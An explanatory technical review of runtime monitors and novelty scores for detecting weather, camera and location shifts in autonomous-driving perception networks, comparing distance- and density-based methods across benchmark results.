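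The PRR ignores how accurate the network is, which matters for driving. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method which changes the network could even raise its ranking by adding mistakes that are easy to spot. The risk-coverage curve avoids this because it starts at the network's own error. The paper recommends the average selective risk over the whole curve as the main measure.

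Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to errors on the predictions ranked most reliable. In the worked case, an error on E, the top-ranked image, counts about 11 times as much as an equal error on B, the first image rejected. They propose averaging the generalised risk instead, which gives E five times the weight of B.

The PRR's other weakness is that pooling affects it as it affects correlation. For the eight day and night images above, the pooled PRR is 0.86, but it is 0 within the day images and 0 within the night images if ties are broken at random. Similarly, a PRR computed on pixels from many images can be high because the score separates easy images from hard ones, even if it cannot find the wrong pixels within any image.

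Networks can also rank differently on shift detection and error prediction. de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, ran both tests on the same networks trained on Cityscapes. The small ResNet-18 was best at telling Cityscapes images from those of IDD and ACDC, but the newer, more accurate networks were better at predicting their own errors on ACDC, as measured by PRR.

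### Should an alarm mean that the network is wrong?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor, a component that watches a network in operation and discards unsafe predictions, should be tested on whether it catches the network's errors, because they define unsafe predictions as wrong ones. They treat unfamiliarity as only a stand-in for error, based on the belief that a network correctly handles inputs like those in its training set.

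They next argue that detecting a shift is a poor stand-in for predicting errors. They simulated a perfect shift detector, which rejected every shifted image and accepted every normal one, on 27 shifted sets of small images with two classifiers. Even when the shifted images showed entirely new classes, which the classifier was certain to get wrong, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of all errors. It caught a smaller share under covariate shift. The errors it missed were all on normal images, so the exact share depends on how many normal images the test includes.

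They also argue that unfamiliarity has no clear boundary. When they brightened the test photographs in steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs stop being normal. Correctness is much easier to define and can be measured with labelled test images. They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. Jaeger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that tests of shift detection give a score credit for accepting familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong.

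Correctness is easy to measure only on labelled images, but an alarm matters most in conditions for which nobody has collected images. Catching errors in rain is only indirect evidence that a score will catch them in a sandstorm. A score computed from the network's internal values may also fail when the network does.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares two monitors for a detector that locates runways for landing aircraft. The first compared four simple properties of each image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The second compared values from the detector's last layer with those from its correct detections in training. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The second monitor caught fewer than 6% of these mistakes. The first caught all of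 them, but only because it rejected every image, including those the detector got right.

### Or that the conditions are untested?

Hodge and colleagues start from the safety case, a documented argument backed by tests that developers use to support their claims about a system's safety. Those claims apply only within the operational design domain, so the system has to detect when it leaves the domain, and may then need to hand over to a person or switch to a safe fallback. On this reasoning, an alarm in untested fog is justified even if the network labels every pixel correctly, because nobody in the vehicle can check the labels and no test shows how often they would be right.

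A novelty score may not be the right tool, because it measures distance from the reference set, which may not match the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the runway training images lay inside the domain they had specified for the detector. Hodge and colleagues also describe parts of a domain that the training data cover poorly. Some limits could be checked more directly, such as darkness with a clock, rain with a rain sensor, or a new country with a satellite position.

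A novelty score can also miss the shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance-based novelty score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Their example is a semantic shift, but the mechanism also applies to weather. Training doesn't push a network to keep features that don't help it choose a label, so a change in those features may not affect the score.

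An unfamiliarity alarm can also reject many images that the detector gets right. Under the heaviest artificial fog, the runway detector was still right on 71% of images, but the monitor based on image properties rejected 94% of those, along with 96% of the images the detector got wrong. In heavy fog, the monitor's alarm therefore gave almost no information about error. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections as a precaution, since they expect such conditions to be rare.

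Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on what the engineers have tested. The detector's stated domain was clear daylight without fog, so by the argument from missing safety evidence, the monitor was right to reject nearly everything. If the engineers had measured the detector's error in heavy fog, judged it acceptable and added fog to the domain, the same rejections would be false alarms. Unfamiliarity alone would no longer be a reason to stop, and a useful score would have to separate the foggy images the detector handles well from those it handles badly. Engineers can make this measurement for fog, rain, snow and night with datasets such as ACDC, so the argument from missing evidence is strongest for conditions that have no labelled images.

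## Novelty scores: distance and density in feature space

To compute a novelty score, a network turns the image into one list of numbers, its feature vector, and a formula measures how far that vector lies from those of the reference set. Researchers have proposed many formulas, but in the tests below the choice of features affects the results more than the choice of formula.

### From an image to one vector

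Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a feature map, a grid of cells with many channels, where each channel responds to a pattern such as an edge or a texture. The grid gets coarser in deeper layers. In many networks the last grid has one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels, so a Cityscapes photograph of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels becomes 64 × 32 cells, or 2,048 in all. With 512 channels, that makes about a million numbers per image.

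Comparing these numbers cell by cell would mostly measure where the cars happen to stand. The usual solution is to average each channel c over the height H and width W of the grid:

f_c = (1 / (H · W)) · Σ F_c(h, w),

where F_c(h, w) is the channel's value in one cell and the sum runs over all cells. The million numbers shrink to a vector of 512.

Averaging reduces the effect of changes confined to a few cells. Suppose fog raises one channel by 1 in every cell, so its average also rises by 1. An unfamiliar object that covers 10 of the 2,048 cells might raise the same channel by 20 in those cells, but the average then rises by only 200/2,048, or about 0.1. The fog moves the vector about ten times as far, although the object changes its own cells 20 times as much. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build a warning framework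 on this difference, using a score for the whole image to detect weather and similar shifts and a separate pixel-by-pixel score to find new objects.

Averaging works less well for night images because night changes features unevenly. If street lamps raise a channel by 1 in half of the cells and darkness lowers it by 1 in the other half, the channel's average does not change. The average also depends on the view. An open motorway shows more sky than a narrow street, so two clear-weather images can have quite different average vectors.

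### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest formula is the plain distance from the image's vector f to μ, the average vector of the reference set. It treats all features alike, although some vary a lot among normal images and some barely vary, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors. It records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features moves together.

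As an invented example, take two features, the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road, both measured in standard deviations from their average. Their correlation is 0.8, because on bright days both are bright. For an image that deviates by a in sky brightness and b in road brightness, the formula becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 2 · 0.8 · a · b) / (1 − 0.8²).

| Image | a | b | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
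|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sunny street | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Dark, wet road under a bright sky | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

By plain distance, the sunny street is twice as unusual as the wet road. The Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because sky and road brightness normally rise and fall together but diverge on the wet road.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate for long vectors. A vector of 2,256 numbers has about 2.5 million distinct variances and covariances, and the Cityscapes training set has only 2,975 images. If there are fewer images than features, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Engineers usually shorten the vector or add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, and the score then depends partly on that choice.

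### Nearest neighbours and Gaussian mixtures

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the reference vectors form a single cloud around their average. A reference set with both day and night images may form two clouds, with the average in the empty space between them.

The nearest-neighbour score does not use an average. It stores all the reference vectors, usually after scaling each to length one, and measures the distance to the k-th closest:

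s_k(f) = ‖f − f_(k)‖,

where f_(k) is the k-th nearest reference vector. If k is 1, a single odd training image can make everything similar to it look familiar. A larger k requires more support. Storing 2,975 vectors of 512 numbers takes only about 6 megabytes, but the search becomes slower as the reference set grows.

A Gaussian mixture describes the reference vectors as several clouds, each with its own centre and shape. The density at f is

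p(f) = Σ_j π_j · N(f; μ_j, Σ_j),

where N is the multivariate normal density, μ_j and Σ_j are the mean and covariance of cloud j, and the weights π_j add up to one. The novelty score is −log p(f), which is high where reference images are rare. With a single cloud, it ranks images exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, choose the number of clouds with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

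A one-feature example shows how much the results of these formulas can differ. Suppose five daytime reference images have values of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and five night images have values of -3, -3.5, -4, -4.5 and -5. A new foggy image has the value 0, and a new ordinary daytime image has the value 4.

| Score | Foggy image (0) | Ordinary day image (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.98 |
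| Distance to third-nearest neighbour | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture of two clouds, −log p | 16.6 | 1.3 |

The foggy image lies exactly at the average, so it is the most familiar image possible by Mahalanobis distance. By both other scores, it is far more novel than the day image.

The result also depends on what the reference set contains. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a weather condition stops being a corner case once it appears in the training data. Similarly, the nearest-neighbour score for a condition falls once the reference set holds k similar images. If an engineer adds k foggy images to the reference set without retraining the perception network, the score for similar fog will fall, but the network's errors in that fog will stay the same.

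### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow estimates density without assuming a number of clouds. It is a network g that learns to turn the reference vectors into points that follow a standard normal distribution, using only steps that can run backwards. The density of a vector f is then

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J(f)|,

where J(f) is the matrix of derivatives of g at f. The determinant corrects for stretching. With a single feature and g(f) = 2f, for example, every distance doubles, and the determinant is 2. The novelty score is again −log p(f), which equals

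½ ‖g(f)‖² − log |det J(f)| + a constant.

A vector therefore scores as novel if g sends it far from the origin, or if g squeezes the space around it.

Keser and colleagues use a design called Real NVP, which keeps the determinant cheap to compute. Each step splits its input into halves x₁ and x₂ and outputs

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ · e^(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t are small networks and the multiplication is element by element. The half x₁ passes through unchanged, so the step is easy to reverse, and the logarithm of its determinant is simply the sum of the outputs of s.

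### How the formulas compare

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested three of these four scores on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They applied artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity, and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated the clean photographs from the corrupted ones.

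| Score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.629 | 0.703 | 0.746 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.659 | 0.721 | 0.789 |
| Normalizing flow (early layers) | 0.497 | 0.551 | 0.736 |

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores used features from the detector YOLOv10-m, while the flow used features from a ResNet, so the flow's row differs from theirs in both features and formula. The flow performed at chance on the mildest corruptions. Becker and colleagues note that density models can assign a low likelihood to a clean image of a new scene and a high likelihood to a degraded image whose simple statistics resemble those of the training images.

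An AUROC of 0.746 can still mean many false alarms. At the strongest severity, a Mahalanobis score threshold that detected 95% of the corrupted images would also have flagged 83% of the clean ones (FPR95).

Distance-based detectors also did better than density-based ones on driving images, in a benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026. The benchmark compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real road scenes. The other two families were reconstruction, which flags images that a network trained on normal images reproduces badly, and generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to tell real images from generated ones. The unfamiliar images came from three artificial weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes chosen to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors had the best and steadiest results overall,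 density-based ones followed closely, and the other two families varied more from one test to the next. The ranking is evidence of how well the detectors spot shifts in generated images, not of how well they predict errors, because the weather was artificial and the measures were AUROC, precision-recall and F1.

### Layers and networks

Early layers respond to edges and fine texture, which noise, blur and fog all change. Later layers combine these into object parts, and training encourages them to produce the same output for sharp and blurred photographs. A novelty score computed from the last layer may therefore miss changes in image quality.

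Becker and colleagues tested this with a simple score, the cosine distance to the average clean vector (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors). With only the last selected layer of YOLOv10-m, the score's AUROC was 0.538 at the mildest severity and 0.648 at the strongest. With six layers from the first to the last, it was 0.636 and 0.804. At the strongest severity, this score beat both the Mahalanobis and the nearest-neighbour scores, which used three of the detector's later feature maps. The normalizing flow also did better at the strongest severity with early layers (0.736) than with late ones (0.615).

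Novelty scores also depend on how the network was originally trained. Large pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 now often supply the features instead of the perception network, because they were trained on far more varied images and because an engineer may not have access to the perception network's inner layers. Keser and colleagues give both reasons.

An encoder trained on varied images may still be insensitive to image quality. Becker and colleagues took features from four image-quality models built on CLIP and measured their distance to the average feature vector of clean images. The AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.56 at every severity, close to chance. They suggest that these features mostly reflect what a picture shows. With the same formula, features from ARNIQA, a model trained to tell kinds of distortion apart, gave an AUROC of 0.736 to 0.857.

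### The degradation manifold

Becker and colleagues' own method trains features to reflect image quality. Images with similar damage lie close together on a surface in feature space, which they call a degradation manifold. They add a small branch to a detector and leave the detector unchanged.

The branch takes feature maps from several layers. It pools each map with a learned weighted average, so that informative cells can count for more, and joins the results into one vector. A small network then compresses this vector into a shorter embedding z, scaled to length one.

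Training needs only clean photographs, which the method degrades artificially:

1. Draw a random sequence of degradations from seven groups (blur, noise, compression, brightness, colour, spatial distortion, and sharpness or contrast), with at most one from each group.
2. Apply the same sequence to two different photographs, with independently drawn strengths. These two form a positive pair, whose embeddings should end up close together.
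3. Crop the central half of each degraded photograph and enlarge it back to full size. The content is largely the same but resolution is lost, so these versions serve as "hard negatives", which should end up apart from the originals.
4. Adjust the branch to reduce a contrastive loss over the whole batch.

For a positive pair with embeddings z_A and z_B, the loss is

ℓ = −log [ e^(cos(z_A, z_B)/τ) / Σ_n e^(cos(z_A, z_n)/τ) ],

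where the sum runs over z_B and all the other embeddings in the batch, and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive pair has a cosine of 0.9, and there are two other embeddings. If their cosines with z_A are 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If they are 0.8, it rises to 0.97, so training pushes them away. The two photographs in a pair show different scenes, so the branch cannot lower the loss by recognising what they show.

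The contrastive loss places similarly degraded images together, but it does not mark which region of the space is normal. Halfway through training, the method therefore starts to keep a clean prototype μ, a running average of the embeddings of clean photographs. The score of a new image is

S(x) = 1 − z(x) · μ.

If the prototype were (1, 0) and an image's embedding were (0.6, 0.8), the score would be 0.4. Engineers would set the alarm threshold on clean images to get the false alarm rate they want, and might have to reset it after changing cameras. The branch adds 0.67 milliseconds to the detector's runtime of 4.87 milliseconds.

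Becker and colleagues keep the branch separate because it should react to noise in the picture, while a detector should find a car whether or not the picture is noisy. When they trained a detector's own features with the contrastive loss alone, its accuracy fell substantially. Training for both goals recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all of it.

### Results on corrupted photographs

On corrupted COCO images, the degradation manifold reached an AUROC of 0.886 at the mildest severity and 0.971 at the strongest, compared with 0.629 and 0.746 for the Mahalanobis distance. The comparison is uneven because the manifold branch trained on artificially degraded images, while the Mahalanobis score used only clean ones. The test corruptions came from a different collection than the training degradations, but both include blur, noise and compression. Becker and colleagues ran several controls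 that help separate the causes of the difference.

| Monitor | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE, a quality score computed from pixels | 0.747 | 0.825 |
| Six layers, no extra training | 0.636 | 0.804 |
| Classifier trained to tell clean from degraded images | 0.854 | 0.902 |
| Degradation manifold without hard negatives | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| Degradation manifold, last layer only | 0.819 | 0.928 |
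| Full degradation manifold | 0.886 | 0.971 |

Most of the gain came from training on degraded examples. An ordinary classifier trained on the same features and degraded images performed far better than the Mahalanobis distance, and the contrastive method improved on the classifier by 0.03 to 0.07. BRISQUE, which does not use a detector, also beat the Mahalanobis distance. Replacing the learned weighted average with a plain one reduced performance by at most 0.03.

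At the mildest severity, even the full method flagged 57% of clean images when its threshold was set to catch 95% of corrupted ones. At the strongest severity, it flagged 9%. Results also varied by type of corruption. Detection of darkened images stayed at chance level (0.49 to 0.51) through the first four of five severity steps, then jumped to 0.98 at the fifth.

### Results in real weather

Becker and colleagues then tested the method on real driving images, including BDD100K, with clear weather as the reference condition. For BDD100K and the Seeing Through Fog dataset, they removed "rainy" images that showed little more than a wet road. They also trained a second version of the branch on artificial weather. All figures are AUROCs.

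| Dataset | Condition | Without artificial weather in training | With artificial weather in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 0.788 | 0.867 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| BDD100K | Heavy rain | 0.650 | 0.885 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 0.910 | 0.973 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 0.642 | 0.813 |
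| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 0.853 | 0.953 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Light rain | 0.603 | 0.776 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Light snow | 0.513 | 0.810 |

Without artificial weather in training, the method detected even the lightest artificial fog on COCO with an AUROC of 0.987, but real dense fog in Seeing Through Fog with only 0.774. The scenes and cameras also differ, so the artificial fog may not be the only reason for the gap. Training on artificial weather improved detection in every row, most of all for light snow, which was at chance without it. But engineers must know in advance which conditions to simulate, which weakens the case for the method in conditions nobody has anticipated. The hand-picked heavy weather is also an easier test than ordinary driving, where drizzle and thin mist are common. Becker and colleagues did not test night separately.

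### Distance and failure

Becker and colleagues also compared separability with the detector's loss of accuracy. For 24 types of degradation at five severities, 120 cases in all, they compared the AUROC with the relative drop in mAP. The rank correlation was 0.85, but the linear correlation was only 0.41 because AUROC cannot exceed 1, while mAP can keep falling. Each case pools a whole set of photographs, so this is evidence that the score follows error across conditions. The 24 types come from the collection on which the branch trained, so the relation is probably weaker for unfamiliar types of degradation.

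The distance is also an unreliable measure of severity. For Gaussian noise, the average distance to the clean prototype tended to fall as the noise grew stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the five severities. The AUROC stayed above 0.999, so an alarm would still have fired, but anyone judging severity by the score would have taken the worst images for the least damaged. The average distance rose with every increase in severity for only 5 of the 19 corruption types in the test collection.

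Becker and colleagues state that the distance does not guarantee a drop in performance on any individual image. They present the score as a warning that the input falls outside normal imaging conditions, not as a calibrated predictor of failure.

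## What novelty scores respond to: weather, place or camera

A dataset of foggy streets usually differs from the reference set in location and camera as well as weather. A novelty score combines these differences into one number, so a high score for foggy images can come from the fog, the place or the camera.

Schmidt and colleagues ran a test that mixes changes in weather, place and camera. They took features from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and scored new images with a Gaussian mixture and with the distance to the 50th-nearest reference vector. Two of their five test sets, Foggy Cityscapes and Rainy Cityscapes, add artificial weather to the Cityscapes photographs. Another, A2D2, is a driving dataset that Audi recorded in southern Germany.

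| Test set, with Cityscapes as reference | AUROC, Gaussian mixture | AUROC, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.9989 | 0.9990 |
| A2D2 | 0.9986 | 0.9985 |
| IDD | 0.9978 | 0.9976 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 0.9907 | 0.9892 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.8450 | 0.8512 |

The two formulas give values that differ by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The values vary much more between datasets and are lowest on the two that share the reference set's camera and streets.

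### Why values near 1 cannot rank shifts by harm

Schmidt and colleagues chose IDD as an example of a major domain change and A2D2 as a minor one, but the mixture score separated A2D2 from Cityscapes slightly better than it separated IDD. The gap of 0.0008 amounts to eight pairs of images in 10,000, so it is not evidence that either shift is larger.

AUROC depends only on which image in each pair scores higher. Suppose normal images score between 1 and 2, images from one new city between 3 and 4, and images from another between 30 and 40. The AUROC is 1 for both cities, although the second city's distances are about ten times as large. The raw distances might still give a ranking, but not a reliable one. In the noise test by Becker and colleagues, the average distance fell as the noise grew stronger.

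The ACDC figure pools four conditions that differ greatly in how much they harm segmentation. If each condition contributes the same number of images, the pooled AUROC is the average of the four separate ones. It is 0.0011 short of 1, so the four shortfalls add up to 0.0044, and no condition can have an AUROC below 0.9956. The score therefore separates rain and night from Cityscapes almost equally well, even though a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes had only half the mIoU at night that it had in rain. Schmidt and colleagues used a different network.

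### What a new camera changes

Cameras differ in how they render colour, sharpen edges, compress files and distort the borders of the picture. A camera's mounting also sets the height of the horizon and how much of the car's bonnet appears. ACDC's pictures come from a GoPro and measure 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, whereas Cityscapes pictures measure 2,048 × 1,024. Resizing both to the same shape makes cars in ACDC look about an eighth wider, relative to their height, than cars in Cityscapes.

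These traces are often small, but every image in a dataset has them. The Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture give the most weight to features that barely vary within the reference set, and a fixed camera produces such features. For example, suppose a new camera raises one feature by 0.5 and rain shifts another by 2. If the standard deviations of these features across Cityscapes are 0.1 and 1, the camera's change is five standard deviations and the rain's is two. The camera then adds 25 to the squared distance and the rain adds 4, even though rain changed its feature by four times as much.

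Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the figures for Rainy Cityscapes are slightly lower because the other real datasets were recorded with different camera sensors. The A2D2 result also supports this explanation, because A2D2's streets are in the same country as most of those in Cityscapes.

They also tested the score on damage to the sensor signal, with the street unchanged. They added random noise at 50 strengths and white boxes at 20 sizes, covering 0.7% to 11.9% of the picture. AUROC almost always rose as the damage grew, with a rank correlation of 0.991 for noise and 0.997 for boxes. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, which is a faint grain of about 2.5 levels on a scale of 0 to 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The score therefore responds to the camera's signal, although this kind of damage is not the same as a change to another working camera.

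Weather alone can also raise novelty scores. Foggy Cityscapes and Rainy Cityscapes add artificial weather to the original Cityscapes photographs, so the camera and streets stay the same. On Foggy Cityscapes, the mixture score's AUROC rose from 0.678 in the lightest fog to 0.872 and then 0.985 in the thickest. On Rainy Cityscapes, AUROC reached 0.9907. However, artificial weather can leave traces that real weather lacks, and the scores may be responding partly to those.

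Datasets can differ even when one is meant to copy the other. ImageNet-V2, a set of everyday photographs, was collected by repeating the procedure used for the older ImageNet. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, found that a classifier trained on labelled examples from both sets told them apart with an AUROC of 0.881. A nearest-neighbour novelty score on the same kind of features reached only 0.503, which is chance. A dataset can thus have a recognisable style that a novelty score does not detect. Driving datasets usually differ more than these two, because nobody tries to match the cameras.

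The following table lists what changes in each comparison.

| Comparison | Weather or light | Place | Camera | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes | Artificial fog | Same | Same | Same |
| Cityscapes and adverse ACDC images | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Cityscapes and IDD | Dust, smog, varied light | Different | Different | Some new |
| Clear and adverse ACDC images | Different | Nearly the same | Same, but partly behind glass | Same |
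| Cityscapes training and validation images | Similar | Other cities | Same | Same |

Scoring ACDC's clear photographs against Cityscapes would show how much of the 0.9989 on ACDC comes from weather. If the clear photographs scored nearly as novel as the foggy ones, the score would mostly reflect the GoPro camera and the Swiss locations. Schmidt and colleagues' results don't include this comparison.

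### Tests that hold the camera fixed

Keser and colleagues accounted for the camera difference by adding ACDC's clear training images to the Cityscapes reference set. The images that defined what was familiar then included ones taken with the GoPro on Swiss roads. They counted clear validation images as normal and adverse validation images as shifted.

Their FPR95 treats normal images as positives, so each figure in the next table is the share of adverse images that are misclassified as normal. The features come from large pretrained encoders, including one from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in text.

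| Encoder and density model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B), flow | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B), mixture | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| CLIP (RN50x64), flow | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| CLIP (RN50x64), mixture | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14), flow | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow was the best detector overall, and it caught 98% of night images, 96% of snow images and 92% of fog images. A novelty score can therefore respond to weather and darkness when the camera is familiar. But the validation set has only 100 images per condition (106 for night), so the difference between fog and snow is four images. The evidence that rain is difficult is stronger, since the detector missed 35 of 100 rain images, though the plausible range for that miss rate is about 26% to 45%.

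The control is imperfect because Sakaridis and colleagues filmed the fog, rain and snow scenes through the windshield, but not the clear and night scenes. The night images are therefore the cleanest comparison. The windshield had at most a limited effect on this detector, since it classified a third of the rain images as normal.

The normal images were also a mixture of the two datasets. If the test used all 500 Cityscapes validation images and all 406 clear ACDC images, a threshold that rejects 5% of them would reject about 45. If all 45 were from ACDC, the false alarm rate on ACDC's clear GoPro images could be 11% instead of 5%.

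It is also unclear whether the reference set included ACDC's clear images. The conference version of Keser and colleagues' paper prints the same figures but says the tests used "the same Cityscapes configuration", without mentioning those images. If the reference set contained only Cityscapes, the camera confound would return. The results fit the longer description better. With DINOv2's largest encoder, the flow flagged every image from IDD but missed 58% of ACDC's rainy images, which would be surprising if the reference set had contained no GoPro images.

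Gabetni and colleagues compared ACDC's normal and adverse images directly and reached an AUROC of 0.828. Their method, S-PUNA, is not an ordinary novelty score. It starts with images known to be normal and a pool of unlabelled images, some of them shifted, and works as follows:

1. It measures how far each image in the pool lies from its nearest normal neighbours. It labels a few of the closest as normal and a few of the farthest as shifted.
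2. In each round, it compares every remaining image's distance to the two groups and adds the clearest cases to each.
3. It stops when the variety of the shifted group begins to fall, which Gabetni and colleagues take as a sign that normal images are slipping in.
4. It trains a small classifier on the resulting labels.

S-PUNA has an advantage over a novelty score because it learns from unlabeled adverse images. Even so, its 0.828 is far below the 0.9989 that Schmidt and colleagues measured between Cityscapes and ACDC. One would expect this gap if much of the separation between the two datasets came from the camera and the place.

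The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the methods differ as well as the controls. Gabetni and colleagues used DINOv2 features, which were among the weakest on ACDC in Keser and colleagues' test. The two results are roughly compatible. If the scores of normal and adverse images were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.828 would mean that 62% of adverse images pass a threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones. Keser and colleagues' flows let 28% to 67% pass with two DINOv2 encoders, depending on the condition. The low AUROC may therefore come largely from the choice of features.

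Results can differ this much even when the camera, place and weather stay the same. Keser and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour score on features from a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes, and its AUROC was 0.57 on the stronger of two levels of artificial fog. Schmidt and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score, also on features from a Cityscapes segmentation network, reached 0.851 on Foggy Cityscapes as a whole. The cleanest way to measure the camera's effect would be to run one detector with and without ACDC's clear images in the reference set, changing nothing else.

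Pretraining on broader data does not explain the differences either. On the stronger artificial fog, a flow on features from a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs had an AUROC of 0.93, while the same flow on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP had 0.86. With the Swin-B encoder, the Grounding DINO version did better than the ImageNet version, at 1.00 against 0.92. Keser and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training supplies enough information to detect changes in weather, and that the broader models help mainly with unfamiliar objects.

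### Why rain is the hardest condition to detect

Rain had the highest miss rate in 14 of the 16 combinations of encoder and density model that Keser and colleagues tabulate. In the other two, which both used CLIP, the miss rate was slightly higher for night images than for rain.

The simplest explanation is that a rainy day looks much like a dry, cloudy one. ACDC's rain images show daytime streets without fog or snow, and many Cityscapes images have the same grey sky and soft light. The remaining differences are a darker, shinier road, some reflections and slightly lower contrast in the distance. By contrast, night changes the brightness of nearly the whole picture, and snow changes the colour of the ground.

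Averaging the features over the image weakens these small changes further. If a wet road raises a channel by 1 in a quarter of the cells and fog raises it by 1 in three quarters of them, the average rises by 0.25 for the wet road and 0.75 for fog.

Keser and colleagues also tested Cityscapes photographs with artificial drops painted on as if they lay on the camera lens. With Grounding DINO, none of these images passed as normal, compared with 35% of ACDC's real rain images under the flow. They point out that ACDC's images capture rain in the scene and not drops on the lens. Perfect performance on painted drops is therefore poor evidence that a score would detect a wet street.

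How a detector ranks different conditions depends partly on what its encoder learned. The conference version concludes that these detectors are more sensitive to sensor faults than to changes in the scene, but the same researchers' CLIP results do not support this as a general rule. With the RN50x64 encoder and a flow, 47% of images with artificial lens flare passed as normal, but only 3% of real snow images did. Flare arises in the camera and snow in the scene, so this detector was more sensitive to the scene change.

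Becker and colleagues found heavy rain harder to detect than heavy snow in DSERT-RoLL but easier in Seeing Through Fog. Rain is also likely to be harder to detect in ordinary driving than in ACDC, which contains only intense rain. A score that misses a third of ACDC's rain images would probably miss a larger share in drizzle.

### Unfamiliar cities

A new city can differ from the reference set in its buildings, trees, road width, lane markings, signs, vehicles, traffic density and driving side, but these differences do not all affect a novelty score equally. Average features discard position, so a mirror image of a street gives almost the same vector as the original, as long as the channels respond equally to patterns and their reflections. Left-hand traffic could therefore have little effect on the score, although it matters greatly to a planner. Fewer trees and more glass fronts could change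 the score a lot, even if cars are no harder to recognise.

IDD is the usual test of an unfamiliar place, and detectors separate it from Cityscapes almost perfectly. In Keser and colleagues' table, no Indian image passed as normal with either CLIP encoder. They consider this natural because IDD combines new kinds of objects with new conditions, which puts it farther from the training data. But IDD also comes from a different camera, and the reference set in this test had no images from that camera. The perfect result could come from auto-rickshaws, dusty light, Indian streets or the lens, so it cannot show that a novelty score detects a new city.

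Cityscapes allows a small test of place with the camera held fixed, because its training and validation images come from different cities. The validation cities are Frankfurt, Lindau and Münster. Keser and colleagues used the training images as the reference set and the validation images as the normal ones. If Schmidt and colleagues did the same, then in 99.86% of pairs, images from these three new cities had lower novelty scores than images from A2D2, which shows German streets through a different camera. This favours the camera explanation, but the cities are quite similar, so the result is weak evidence about a move to another continent.

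A stronger test would use the same type of camera in two distant places. The nuScenes dataset allows this because its makers drove cars with identical sensors in Boston and Singapore. People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, and the buildings, plants and traffic also differ. An engineer could build the reference set from clear daytime drives in Boston, then compare other Boston drives with clear daytime drives in Singapore. Each drive should be entirely in the reference set or entirely in the test set, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and would make the Boston test images look too familiar. Sakaridis and colleagues note that nuScenes has boxes around objects but no label for every pixel, so it is better suited to tests that also measure detection error than to tests of segmentation.

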